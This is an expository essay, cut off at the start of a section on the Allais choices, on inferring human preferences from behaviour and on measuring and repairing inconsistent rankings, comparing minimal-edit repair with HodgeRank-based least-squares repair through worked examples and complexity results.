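The model has three parts. A policy π specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. So even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any set of preferences.

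Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The person might value nothing and just happen to behave that way. They might value exactly the actions they take, and so never make a mistake. Or they might hate exactly those actions and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. Each of these explanations takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself.

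Simplicity doesn't even separate a plausible set of preferences from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long as before.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". It is also a conjecture that plausible explanations are longer than absurd ones, though the argument for it is good. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and a full account of a person would have to specify separately how large this effect is for chocolate and for wine.

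Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite aims lead to the same move. Alice, a poker player, has a full house and calls Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her. She may want to win money and believe, from the odds, that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confident manner, that he probably has them.

We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but this helps only if we assume that she still wants the same thing and acts sensibly to get it. We could also ask her, but her answer is more behaviour, and we would have to assume that she was sincere and knew what she wanted.

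An algorithm therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's motives and errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how an algorithm can proceed once it has such assumptions. They assumed that people may have false beliefs, may make random errors and may discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the utility of an outcome d days away by

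1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. With k = 1, and utility equal to money, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 today, and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind.

The model includes two kinds of impatient people. Naive people do not foresee that they will change their minds. They set off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, come to a donut shop on the way and go in there instead. Sophisticated people foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

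The algorithm considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, impatience and error rate, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is given the observed actions:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent).

In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

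When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the model, since the margin of error includes an even split. In another experiment, people had to explain a single trip while knowing nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge. They cited false beliefs or a preference for one donut shop over another more often than temptation.

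The model also assumes that a person's real preferences are the ones without discounting. Someone could accept every observation and still conclude that the agent prefers donuts, if they think a desire for donuts at the shop door is as real as a plan made at home.

### Counting the choices that do not fit

Suppose a fourth friend, Dev, has kept a record of twelve Saturdays. Some outings weren't available every week.

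| Available | Chosen | Number of Saturdays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach, museum | Beach | 5 |
| Museum, hike | Museum | 4 |
| Beach, hike | Hike | 1 |
| Beach, museum, hike | Hike | 2 |

No ranking fits all twelve choices. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of observations that we must discard so that one ranking fits the rest. The swaps index, from Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, also depends on how bad each choice looks. For every choice, it counts the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one. If f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person chose a from the set A, the index is

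min over rankings P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P places above a).

Two rankings come closest to Dev's choices.

| Ranking, best first | Choices to discard | Swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach, museum, hike | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 |
| Hike, beach, museum | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The other four rankings score at least seven on either count. The Houtman–Maks index is therefore 3/12, or 0.25, and the swaps index is 4/12, or about 0.33. Dev's top preference also depends on the measure. The beach comes first if we discard as few choices as possible, but the hike comes first if we count swaps, because on two Saturdays he chose the hike over both other outings.

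A related measure for preference graphs is the size of the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. If each of Dev's choices adds an arrow from the outing he chose to every outing he rejected, this set consists of the four arrows from the museum to the hike. Its size always equals the number of swaps, because a swap is an arrow that points up the ranking. If we drew at most one arrow in each direction between two outings, we would have to remove only one arrow, and the graph would not show that that arrow represented four choices.

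The swaps index distinguishes small lapses from large ones. Suppose someone's choices among ten options are coherent except for one lapse. The lapse adds one swap if they pick the second-best option and nine if they pick the worst. The Houtman–Maks index counts either lapse as one observation to discard.

Apesteguia and Ballester also proved that counting swaps recovers a person's true ranking if their mistakes come from independent random shocks to how much they value each option. The proof assumes that the exact frequencies of choices are known, so the ranking recovered from a short record can still be wrong. They obtained similar results for some systematic biases, including people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, but only under conditions on how often each situation arises. Choosing a measure can therefore involve an assumption about how people make mistakes.

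Counting swaps can also overrule a direct comparison. Suppose that in 100 choices Dev picks the beach over the museum 49 times, the museum over the hike 49 times, the hike over the beach once, and the museum once from all three. The ranking with the fewest swaps puts the beach above the hike, although he never chose the beach when the hike was available. Apesteguia and Ballester contrast this with a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. That rule would put the hike above the beach. Following the larger body of evidence seems better if the single choice of the hike was a mistake, but not if the comparisons with the museum were unreliable.

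### Measuring incoherence in money

Economists often study purchases, where prices provide another way to measure incoherence. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket A in May, when basket B would have cost $6. In June, she spends $10 on basket B, when A would have cost $9. She buys the more expensive basket each time, so her purchases imply that she prefers A to B in May and B to A in June.

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculate how much a trader could make from this. If the same prices recurred, the trader could buy B for $6 at May prices and A for $9 at June prices, then sell each to her for $10, making a profit of $4 + $1 = $5. The money pump index divides this profit by her total spending, giving 5/20, or 25 per cent.

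Afriat's efficiency index allows for some waste. We count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the highest value of e below which no cycles remain. In June, basket A would have cost 90 per cent of what she spent, so when e is below 0.9, that purchase no longer shows that she prefers B to A. The cycle then disappears, so the index is 0.9. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, interpret an index below 1 as a sign that a person spends more than they need to reach the utility they are aiming for.

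If basket B had cost only $2 in May, the money pump index would have risen to 45 per cent, but Afriat's index would have stayed at 0.9, because Afriat's index depends on where the cycle is easiest to break. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases for which Afriat's index is 1, the score for perfect coherence, while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Both measures require prices, so neither applies directly to most of the values an aggregation procedure would have to handle, such as people's views on liberty or friendship.

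### How coherent people are

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 periods of four weeks and looked for cycles of up to four periods. They found violations in 396 households, or 80 per cent. Most were small, with an average index of about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month on food.

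Some of these violations may not be real, because the researchers used shelf prices and shoppers with coupons sometimes paid less. In a statistical test, pricing errors of this kind could account for every violation. The test was lenient by design, but it rejected 5 per cent of the violations as too large only after the researchers cut the assumed size of the errors to a fifth of its original value.

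They also simulated households that divided the same budgets among the products at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the standard, far fewer than among the real households. A lack of violations may therefore mean only that a person had few opportunities to contradict themselves.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a large experiment and scored how consistent each person's choices were with maximising some utility function. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This association changed little when they controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results in addition to current income, education and family structure. As in the grocery data, people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent.

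The link with wealth suggests that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that coherence makes people richer. The differences between groups are a practical concern for aggregation, because a procedure that gave less weight to incoherent people would tend to give less weight to the poor and the less educated.

### Why distance is harder to compute than detection

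A computer can easily check whether a preference graph contains a cycle. It repeatedly removes an option that no arrow points to, along with that option's arrows. If this eventually removes every option, there is no cycle. If every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it, those options contain a cycle. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph, so a computer can check thousands of options quickly.

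Measuring the distance to coherence can require searching through possible rankings. Dev's three outings have six rankings, but 20 options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that the Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard to compute, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Unless NP-hard problems turn out to be easy, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a fixed multiple of the right one.

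Afriat's index is an exception, and Cherchye and colleagues give a fast exact algorithm for it. Lowering e can only remove evidence of preferences, so a program can find the threshold by repeating the check for cycles at different values of e. The money pump index has no such shortcut. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four periods. They probably missed little, since going from cycles of two periods to cycles of up to four revealed only one more household with violations.

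NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and optimisation software can compute the Houtman–Maks index in seconds for data sets of the size that experiments usually produce, but an aggregation procedure might have to handle far more options. Repairing preferences would require the same search, because finding the fewest choices to discard, or the fewest swaps, also means finding a ranking closest to what the person chose.

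## Repairing inconsistent rankings of certain outcomes

niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares two ways of repairing a person's preferences. Minimal-edit repair keeps as many of the person's comparisons as possible, while least-squares repair gives each option a score and fits the scores to the comparisons.

Both methods apply to preferences between outcomes that are certain, such as a day at the beach and a day at the museum. The continuity and independence axioms concern only lotteries, so these preferences can violate the axioms only by being incomplete or intransitive.

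### Minimal-edit repair

Minimal-edit repair starts from a preference graph and looks for the strict rankings that differ from it by the fewest arrows. Adding an arrow is one edit and removing an arrow is another, so reversing an arrow takes two. The simplest algorithm has three steps:

1. List every strict ranking of the options, and draw each one as a graph with an arrow from every option to each option below it.
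2. For each ranking, count the arrows that appear in its graph or in the person's graph but not in both.
3. Return all the rankings with the lowest count.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranking A, B, C reverses only the preference for C over A, which takes two edits. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also reverse one preference each. The other three rankings each reverse two preferences, which takes four edits. The algorithm therefore returns three equally good rankings, each with a different option at the top.

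niplav also gives a stepwise version. It first finds every minimum feedback arc set. For each one, it breaks the cycles by removing those arrows from a copy of the graph, then lists the rankings that respect all the remaining arrows. It builds each ranking from the top by repeatedly picking an option that no remaining arrow points to. In the example, each of the three arrows is a minimum feedback arc set by itself, and removing it leaves one possible ranking.

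niplav proves that the two versions always return the same rankings. The reason is that every strict ranking of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. If the person's graph has e arrows and the repair removes r of them, it must add n(n − 1)/2 − (e − r) new ones. The total number of edits is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 − e + 2r,

and since n and e are fixed, making the fewest edits means removing the fewest arrows.

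The method handles ties and gaps badly. Filling a gap or breaking a tie takes one edit, whichever option ends up higher, so the method treats "I find these equally good" the same as "I can't compare these". It also changes some preferences that were already coherent, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow ties but the method returns only strict rankings.

### Least-squares repair

Least-squares repair can also use the strengths of preferences. Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank things like films and online sellers from ratings. Most people rate only a few of the options, and some options get far more ratings than others.

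The method, called HodgeRank, gives each option i a score sᵢ. If mᵢⱼ is the strength with which the person prefers i to j, counted as negative when they prefer j, the scores minimise

Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum includes each compared pair once. At the minimum, the differences between an option's score and the scores of the options compared with it add up to the sum of its stated strengths. If the person has compared every pair, and we set the zero point so that the scores add up to zero, this gives

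sᵢ = (sum of mᵢⱼ over all other options j) / n.

Suppose the person with the cycle prefers A to B by 4, B to C by 3, and C to A by 1. A wins by 4 and loses by 1, so its score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. B's score is (3 − 4)/3 = −1/3, and C's is (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3. The ranking is A, B, C.

| Preference | Stated strength | Score difference | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
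| C over A | 1 | −5/3 | 8/3 |

The remainder is the same on every arrow, so least squares has split the preferences into a part that scores can explain and a pure cycle of strength 8/3. When some comparisons are missing, Jiang and colleagues' method can divide the remainder further, into inconsistencies within groups of three options and those that appear only around longer loops.

They use the size of the remainder to test whether the ranking is meaningful. Their cyclicity ratio is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared strengths, which here is (64/3)/26, or about 0.82. When they ranked six films from Netflix ratings, their best method had a ratio of 0.30, and they still advised against trusting the positions of two films, *Witness* and *October Sky*.

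When the remainder is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycle, so they would hesitate to rank A, B and C at all. A repair procedure has to return a ranking, so it keeps the scores and discards the remainder, even though the remainder contains most of what the person said.

niplav's version for ordinary preference graphs, HodgeResolve, gives every arrow a strength of 1 and ranks the options by their scores. If two options have the same score, they tie. The cycle then gives all three options a score of zero, so HodgeResolve returns indifference between all of them. Worsnip's academic would learn that he was indifferent between writing, volunteering and watching television, although he had a preference in every comparison.

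### How least squares can reverse a transitive ranking

Least-squares repair can change a ranking that has no cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 5, and A to C by 1. The preferences are transitive, with A first, B second and C third. The scores are

- A: (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (5 − 1)/3 = 4/3
- C: (−5 − 1)/3 = −2.

B is now above A, even though the person prefers A to B and no other preference contradicts this.

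The strengths are still inconsistent. If they are differences in utility, they have to add up, so someone who prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 5 should prefer A to C by 6, not 1. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this kind of inconsistency from intransitivity, which depends only on the order of the options. Least squares repairs both kinds, but here it makes the strengths consistent by reversing the preference for A over B, even though the original order was transitive.

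If A and B were the only options, A would come first. Adding C changes this because the person prefers B to C by 5 and A to C by only 1, which suggests that B is 4 better than A. Least squares gives the direct comparison twice as much weight as this indirect one, so

s_A − s_B = (2 × 1 − 4)/3 = −2/3.

With n options and every pair compared, the direct comparison of two options has a weight of 2/n, and each comparison through a third option has a weight of 1/n. With 20 options, a person's direct comparison of A and B has only a tenth of the total weight.

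The same thing happens in the Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Jiang and colleagues show that HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the Borda count when every voter ranks all the options and each comparison has the same strength. The Borda count can also rank another option above one that a majority prefers to every alternative.

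Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the strengths mean. If they are rough measurements of a stable utility function, the scores are a sensible estimate, and the slight preference for A over B may be an error. But if the person thought hard about A and B and guessed the strengths, the method has replaced a considered judgement with a guess.

Jiang and colleagues test for this problem. For three options, they divide the remainder on an arrow by the score difference between the pair, and treat the pair's order as unreliable if the result is above 1 or below −1. The remainder here is 5/3 in size on every arrow, which is two and a half times the score difference between A and B but less than the difference between either of them and C. By this test, the order of A and B is unreliable, but the ranking of both above C is not. Every pair in the earlier cycle fails the test.

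A weighted form of minimal-edit repair avoids reversing the transitive ranking. It removes the arrows with the lowest total strength rather than the fewest arrows. In the cycle, it would remove C over A, which has a strength of 1, and return the ranking A, B, C. In the transitive example, it would remove nothing. When the strengths come from voters' rankings, this is Kemeny's rule, a voting method that selects the order with the fewest disagreements with the voters.

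Kemeny's rule and the Borda count can produce almost completely different orders. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin that each method always ranks the other's top option above the other's bottom option, but the two orders don't have to match in any other way. The advantage of the Borda count is that its scores show how far apart options are, whereas Kemeny's rule only gives an order.

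Least squares also fills in missing comparisons. Suppose a person prefers A to B and C to D and has made no other comparisons. Nothing connects the two pairs, so the data can't show whether A is better than D. With every strength set to 1, the standard solution scores A and C at 1/2 and B and D at −1/2, which ranks A above D and equal to C. Those comparisons come from the choice of zero point, not from the person. In a shorter summary of the work, niplav (2023) explains that the von Neumann–Morgenstern standard was chosen for convenience, not as an endorsement. Someone who rejects completeness would have no reason to add these preferences.

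If some comparisons are missing but the options are still connected, the order of two options can depend on a comparison that involves neither of them. Suppose the person prefers A to C by 1 and B to D by 1, and the only other comparison is between C and D. Then A ranks above B if the person prefers C to D, and below B if they prefer D to C. This seems reasonable, because A and B are linked only through C and D.

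*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) shows that no method can both ignore comparisons between other options and always rank an option higher when its results are clearly better. Least squares meets the second requirement, which the paper describes as more plausible.

### Running time

HodgeRank only has to solve a set of linear equations, which takes about n³ steps for n options. Doubling the number of options therefore multiplies the work by eight. According to *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015), researchers used a variant of HodgeRank to rank 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings. Dividing the remainder into its two parts is much slower and can take about n⁹ steps.

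Minimal-edit repair is NP-hard, as niplav proves using Slater's problem, which is also NP-hard. Slater's problem is to find a ranking that reverses as few arrows as possible in a tournament, a preference graph with exactly one arrow between every two options. Each reversal takes two edits, so a fast algorithm for minimal-edit repair would also solve Slater's problem quickly. The same argument applies if we want only one of the best rankings.

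In the 2000s, researchers proved that the problem is NP-hard for tournaments, which settled a long-standing open question, according to *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018). Later results show that some versions that seem easier are also hard.

Finding out whether a particular option comes first in at least one best ranking may be even harder. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) places this question among the hardest that a computer could answer quickly if it could submit many NP problems at once and get all the answers immediately. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that repairing the majority's preferences is NP-hard even when only three people have ranked the options. The preferences of Ana, Bilal and Chloe could therefore be hard to repair if they had enough outings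 to choose from.

When the person has compared every pair, the arrows form a tournament, and an algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the smallest number of removals in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) also gives exact polynomial-time algorithms for tournaments in which the smallest total weight of arrows whose removal breaks all the cycles always equals the largest number of cycles that fit within the arrows' weights.

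However, a ranking that removes nearly as few arrows as possible may be very different from the best one. Even the three best rankings of the simple cycle put different options first.

### The number of results

A procedure that has to guide action should preferably return one ranking. Minimal-edit repair often returns several. If the person has no preferences, it returns all n! rankings of the n outcomes, because each requires the same number of new arrows.

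niplav counted the results for every preference graph with up to five options and for samples of larger graphs.

| Options | Average number of rankings returned | Graphs with only one result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each added option. niplav conjectures that it grows without limit, but could not prove this. The average covers all possible graphs, most of which contain many gaps and ties. A person who had compared every pair strictly would usually leave fewer possibilities open.

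One suggestion is to treat each result as one voter's ranking and combine them with a voting method. But if the results are the three rankings of the simple cycle, pairwise majority voting produces the same cycle again, and the Borda count gives a three-way tie.

Least-squares repair returns a single ranking partly because we allow ties. If we require a strict ranking, we have to break the ties, and there can again be as many as n! possible results.

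### What each method preserves

A repair should leave strict, complete and transitive preferences alone. Minimal-edit repair does this because such preferences need no edits, and HodgeResolve does it because the number of wins falls steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. niplav instead argues that HodgeResolve's scores reproduce the strengths exactly, which is wrong. If someone ranks A, B and C in that order and every preference has a strength of 1, the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. These scores give the right order, but the differences between them are 2/3 or 4/3 instead of 1.

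This guarantee doesn't extend to the version with strengths, as the reversal of A and B showed.

A more demanding criterion is that the repair should preserve a person's preferences within a domain where they are already consistent. In niplav's example, someone has consistent preferences about fruit and about dairy products, but not about food in general, and we would like the repair to leave their preferences about fruit unchanged.

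niplav calls a group of options a maximal consistent subgraph if the person ranks the group strictly and completely without cycles, and no other option could join without spoiling this. We can call it a maximal consistent subset. The criterion requires every such subset to keep its order in at least one of the repaired rankings.

Neither method meets it. Suppose someone prefers a hike to the beach, the beach to both the museum and the cinema, and both of those to a hike. They have no preference between the museum and the cinema. These preferences form two cycles, one through the museum and one through the cinema, and both include the preference for a hike over the beach. Minimal-edit repair can break both cycles by removing that preference. It returns two rankings, both with the beach first and the hike last.

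The hike and the beach form a maximal consistent subset, because adding either of the other outings creates a cycle or a missing comparison. Neither ranking keeps the order of these two outings. HodgeResolve also puts the beach first and the hike last, with the museum and cinema tied between them.

This may be the right answer. Two chains of preferences, each with two links, contradict the preference for the hike over the beach. But if the person cares more about that comparison than about the others, the graph cannot represent this.

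In niplav's samples, minimal-edit repair preserved more than HodgeResolve, the least-squares repair. With seven options, a maximal consistent subset survived on average in 93 per cent of the rankings that minimal-edit repair returned, against 83 per cent for HodgeResolve. HodgeResolve's figure fell to 70 per cent with ten options. The comparison is biased towards HodgeResolve, because a preference counts as preserved even if the repair turned it into a tie.

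The seven-option sample for minimal-edit repair had only 1,580 graphs, but the difference was similar across about 91,000 sampled graphs with six options. The published counts and percentages for minimal-edit repair don't match for three to five options, so the results for larger graphs are better evidence. niplav conjectures that as graphs grow, minimal-edit repair preserves almost none of the maximal consistent subsets on average.

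Another criterion is that a repair should preserve complete dominance. One group of options completely dominates the rest if the person strictly prefers every option in it to every option outside it. For example, someone who can't decide between several concerts but prefers them all to any lecture should still prefer every concert to every lecture after the repair.

niplav proves that minimal-edit repair always preserves complete domination. The idea is simple. If a repaired ranking put a lecture above a concert, then somewhere in the ranking a lecture would stand immediately above a concert. Swapping those two would restore the person's preference without affecting any other pair, so it would save two edits. The ranking could not have been among the closest.

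For HodgeResolve, niplav only conjectured this. It held for every graph with up to five options and for random samples of graphs with up to 13. It is easy to prove if there is exactly one arrow between every two options. Suppose the dominating group has *a* members and the other group has *b*. Each member of the dominating group has at least *b* wins and at most *a* − 1 losses. Each member of the other group has at most *b* − 1 wins and at least *a* losses. Wins minus losses is therefore at least 2 higher for any dominating option than for any option in the other group, so its score is higher.

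But the conjecture is false when comparisons are missing. Suppose there are ten options, with four in a top group, four in a middle group, and two others called U and V. The person prefers every top option to every middle option, every middle option to U, and all nine other options to V. They have made no other comparisons. V should come last, but the scores are:

| Options | Wins | Losses | Score |
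| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the top four | 5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Each of the middle four | 2 | 4 | −0.20 |
| U | 1 | 4 | −0.94 |
| V | 0 | 9 | −0.90 |

V ranks above U, even though the person prefers U to V and there are no cycles. We can check the scores because an option's score differences must add up to its wins minus its losses. For U, the differences add up to 4 × (−0.94 + 0.20) + (−0.94 + 0.90) = −3, which matches its one win minus four losses.

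The method makes this mistake because it gives every arrow the same strength. The person compared V directly with the top group, so the method places V one step below that group. The person never compared U with the top group, so the method places U by way of the middle group, about two steps below the top. Random graphs rarely contain such a regular pattern, which may be why the mistake did not show up in the samples.

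| Criterion | Minimal-edit repair | HodgeResolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves strict, complete and transitive rankings unchanged | Yes (proved) | Yes (proved) |
| Runs in polynomial time | No, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms | Yes, in about n³ steps |
| Returns a single result | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Preserves every maximal consistent subset in some result | No (counterexample) | No (counterexample) |
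| Preserves complete domination | Yes (proved) | Yes with exactly one arrow per pair (proved), but not in general (counterexample) |

### Why no short list can preserve every consistent subset

A different algorithm might preserve every maximal consistent subset, but niplav proves that it would sometimes have to return an enormous number of rankings.

The proof uses n three-option cycles, ordered from highest to lowest. In each cycle, the person prefers option α to β, β to γ, and γ to α. They also prefer every option in a higher cycle to every option in a lower one.

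A maximal consistent subset must contain exactly two options from each cycle. If it contained all three, it would include the cycle. If it contained fewer than two, we could add another option from that cycle without creating an inconsistency, because the preferences between different cycles agree. Each cycle has three possible pairs of options, so n cycles give 3ⁿ maximal consistent subsets.

Any single ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, since keeping all three would make it cyclic. It can therefore preserve at most 2ⁿ of the subsets. To preserve every subset in at least one ranking, an algorithm needs at least

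3ⁿ / 2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

rankings. With ten cycles, or 30 options, it needs at least 58. With 33 cycles, or 99 options, it needs more than 600,000.

This number grows faster than any polynomial, so no algorithm can both preserve every maximal consistent subset and always return a polynomial number of rankings. Therefore, no algorithm can preserve them all and write out its results in polynomial time. The post's conclusion misstates this second result as a conflict between polynomial running time and a polynomial number of results, but HodgeResolve achieves both if we allow ties.

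niplav adds that a compact description might soften the result. For the stacked cycles, we don't need to list every ranking. We can say that the cycles stay in their order and that each one independently allows the rankings α, β, γ or β, γ, α or γ, α, β. This takes only one line for each cycle, although it describes 3ⁿ rankings. niplav suspects that other graphs have no such shortcut but did not find one.

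Even with a compact description, someone who has to choose one outing from the top cycle needs to know which of its three rankings to follow.

### Manipulation by voters

People repairing their own preferences have little reason to misreport them. But if HodgeRank combines several people's ratings, some of those people can gain by misreporting theirs.

In niplav's example, three voters each rate two of three options. The first voter gives A 4 points and B 3, the second gives B 4 and C 3, and the third gives C 4 and A 3. Each option wins one comparison by 1 and loses another by 1, so all three score zero. But if the first voter reports 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, the scores become 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so A wins.

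The first voter exaggerated the preference for A over B and also added an opinion about C. The exaggeration alone would have been enough. If the voter had reported 5 for A and 3 for B and left C unrated, A would have scored 1/3, C zero and B −1/3.

An outsider who can alter the data can do more. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) presents a method for changing comparisons so that HodgeRank produces a ranking the attacker chose in advance, even if the attacker has incomplete information. The method worked in simulations and on several real data sets. *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* (2024) considers an attacker who adds false comparisons a few at a time while the system is collecting data. In a simulation with ten options, this also made HodgeRank produce the attacker's chosen ranking.

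If minimal-edit repair doesn't use preference strengths, people can't exaggerate them, but they can still lie about the order of their preferences. For the majority cycle of Ana, Bilal and Chloe, it would return three rankings, one of which puts Ana's last choice, the hike, first. If she falsely reports that she prefers the museum to the beach, the majority prefers the museum to both other outings. The cycle disappears, and the method returns only one ranking, with the museum first.

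## Repairing inconsistent preferences between gambles

Most choices have uncertain results, so a record of preferences has to include lotteries. Preferences between lotteries can violate continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. There are also infinitely many lotteries, since even two outcomes give a different one for every probability between 0 and 1.

### Recording preferences between lotteries

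One way to handle so many lotteries is to record only the preferences between outcomes and how strong each one is. If the strengths are additive, so that the strength of A over B plus that of B over C equals that of A over C, they determine a utility function, and expected utility ranks every lottery. If they aren't, HodgeRank can find the scores for outcomes that fit the strengths as closely as possible.

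niplav considered this method and found a simple pattern that it can't record. Suppose someone will end up at either the beach or the museum. They prefer a 75 per cent chance of the beach to a 25 per cent chance, which suggests that they like the beach more. But they also prefer a 30 per cent chance of the beach to a 70 per cent chance, which suggests the opposite. An arrow in each direction would show that there is a conflict, but nobody could work out from the two strengths which lotteries the person preferred.

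The alternative is to record a preference between every pair of lotteries. In general, no computer can store this record, because there are uncountably many lotteries and most patterns of preference between them have no finite description. niplav found no way to repair such preferences and concluded that neither structure was satisfactory. A commenter suggested restricting the preferences just enough to make them manageable, for example by requiring continuity or by limiting the computation that produces them.

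The task is easier for a procedure that works from people's answers, because it has only a finite list of comparisons. An exact test can determine whether any utility function fits such a list.

### Testing a finite list

We can write a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. If someone prefers lottery p to lottery q, let d = p − q. For a utility function u, let u·d be the sum of each outcome's utility times its entry in d. This sum is the average utility of p minus that of q, so u fits the preference when u·d > 0.

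Suppose the person has made m strict comparisons, with differences d₁, …, dₘ. Some utility function fits them all exactly when no weighted average of the differences is zero. A weighted average here is

w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

One half of the proof is short. If u fits every comparison, then multiplying u by a weighted average of the differences gives an average of positive numbers, which is positive. So the weighted average of the differences can't be zero.

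The other half uses the separating hyperplane theorem, which says that if a point lies outside a closed convex set, some flat surface has the point on one side and the set on the other. Let C be the set of all the weighted averages, and suppose that it doesn't contain zero. Let c be the member of C nearest to zero, and d any other member. The points on the line from c to d also belong to C, so none of them is nearer to zero than c. A point a small fraction t of the way along has squared distance

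|c|² + 2t c·(d − c) + t²|d − c|².

If c·(d − c) were negative, this would be less than |c|² for small t. So c·(d − c) is at least zero, which means c·d is at least |c|² and therefore positive. We can take c as the utility function, and it fits every comparison.

The test can also be explained with two schemes for giving the person a lottery. Both schemes pick one of the comparisons at random, using the weights as probabilities. The first then gives the person the lottery they preferred, and the second gives them the one they rejected. If the weighted average is zero, both schemes give every outcome the same probability, so they are the same lottery. But independence and transitivity imply that the person should prefer the first scheme.

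Cycles are a special case. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the differences are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which average to zero. Missing comparisons don't cause a failure, because the test only checks whether some utility function fits the comparisons the person has made. The test also can't detect violations of continuity. Someone may refuse to accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar, but a low enough utility for death will fit any finite list of such refusals. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) therefore describes continuity as empirically untestable.

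A computer can run the test by linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) describes the method for a complete ranking of lotteries. We put the differences in the rows of a matrix A and look for a u with Au > 0. Linear programs can't include strict inequalities, but any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, so it is enough to look for a u that makes every entry of Au at least 1.

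*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) generalizes the theorem to allow ties. When all the probabilities are rational numbers, the cancelling weights can be too, so any conflict can be shown by repeating some comparisons a whole number of times.

If no utility function fits, the program can return the weights that cancel, which identify a set of conflicting comparisons. With n outcomes, there is always a conflict involving at most n comparisons, by Carathéodory's theorem in geometry. A person can therefore see where their preferences clash without reading the whole list.

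### The Allais choices

The Allais choices involve four lotteries over three sums of money.

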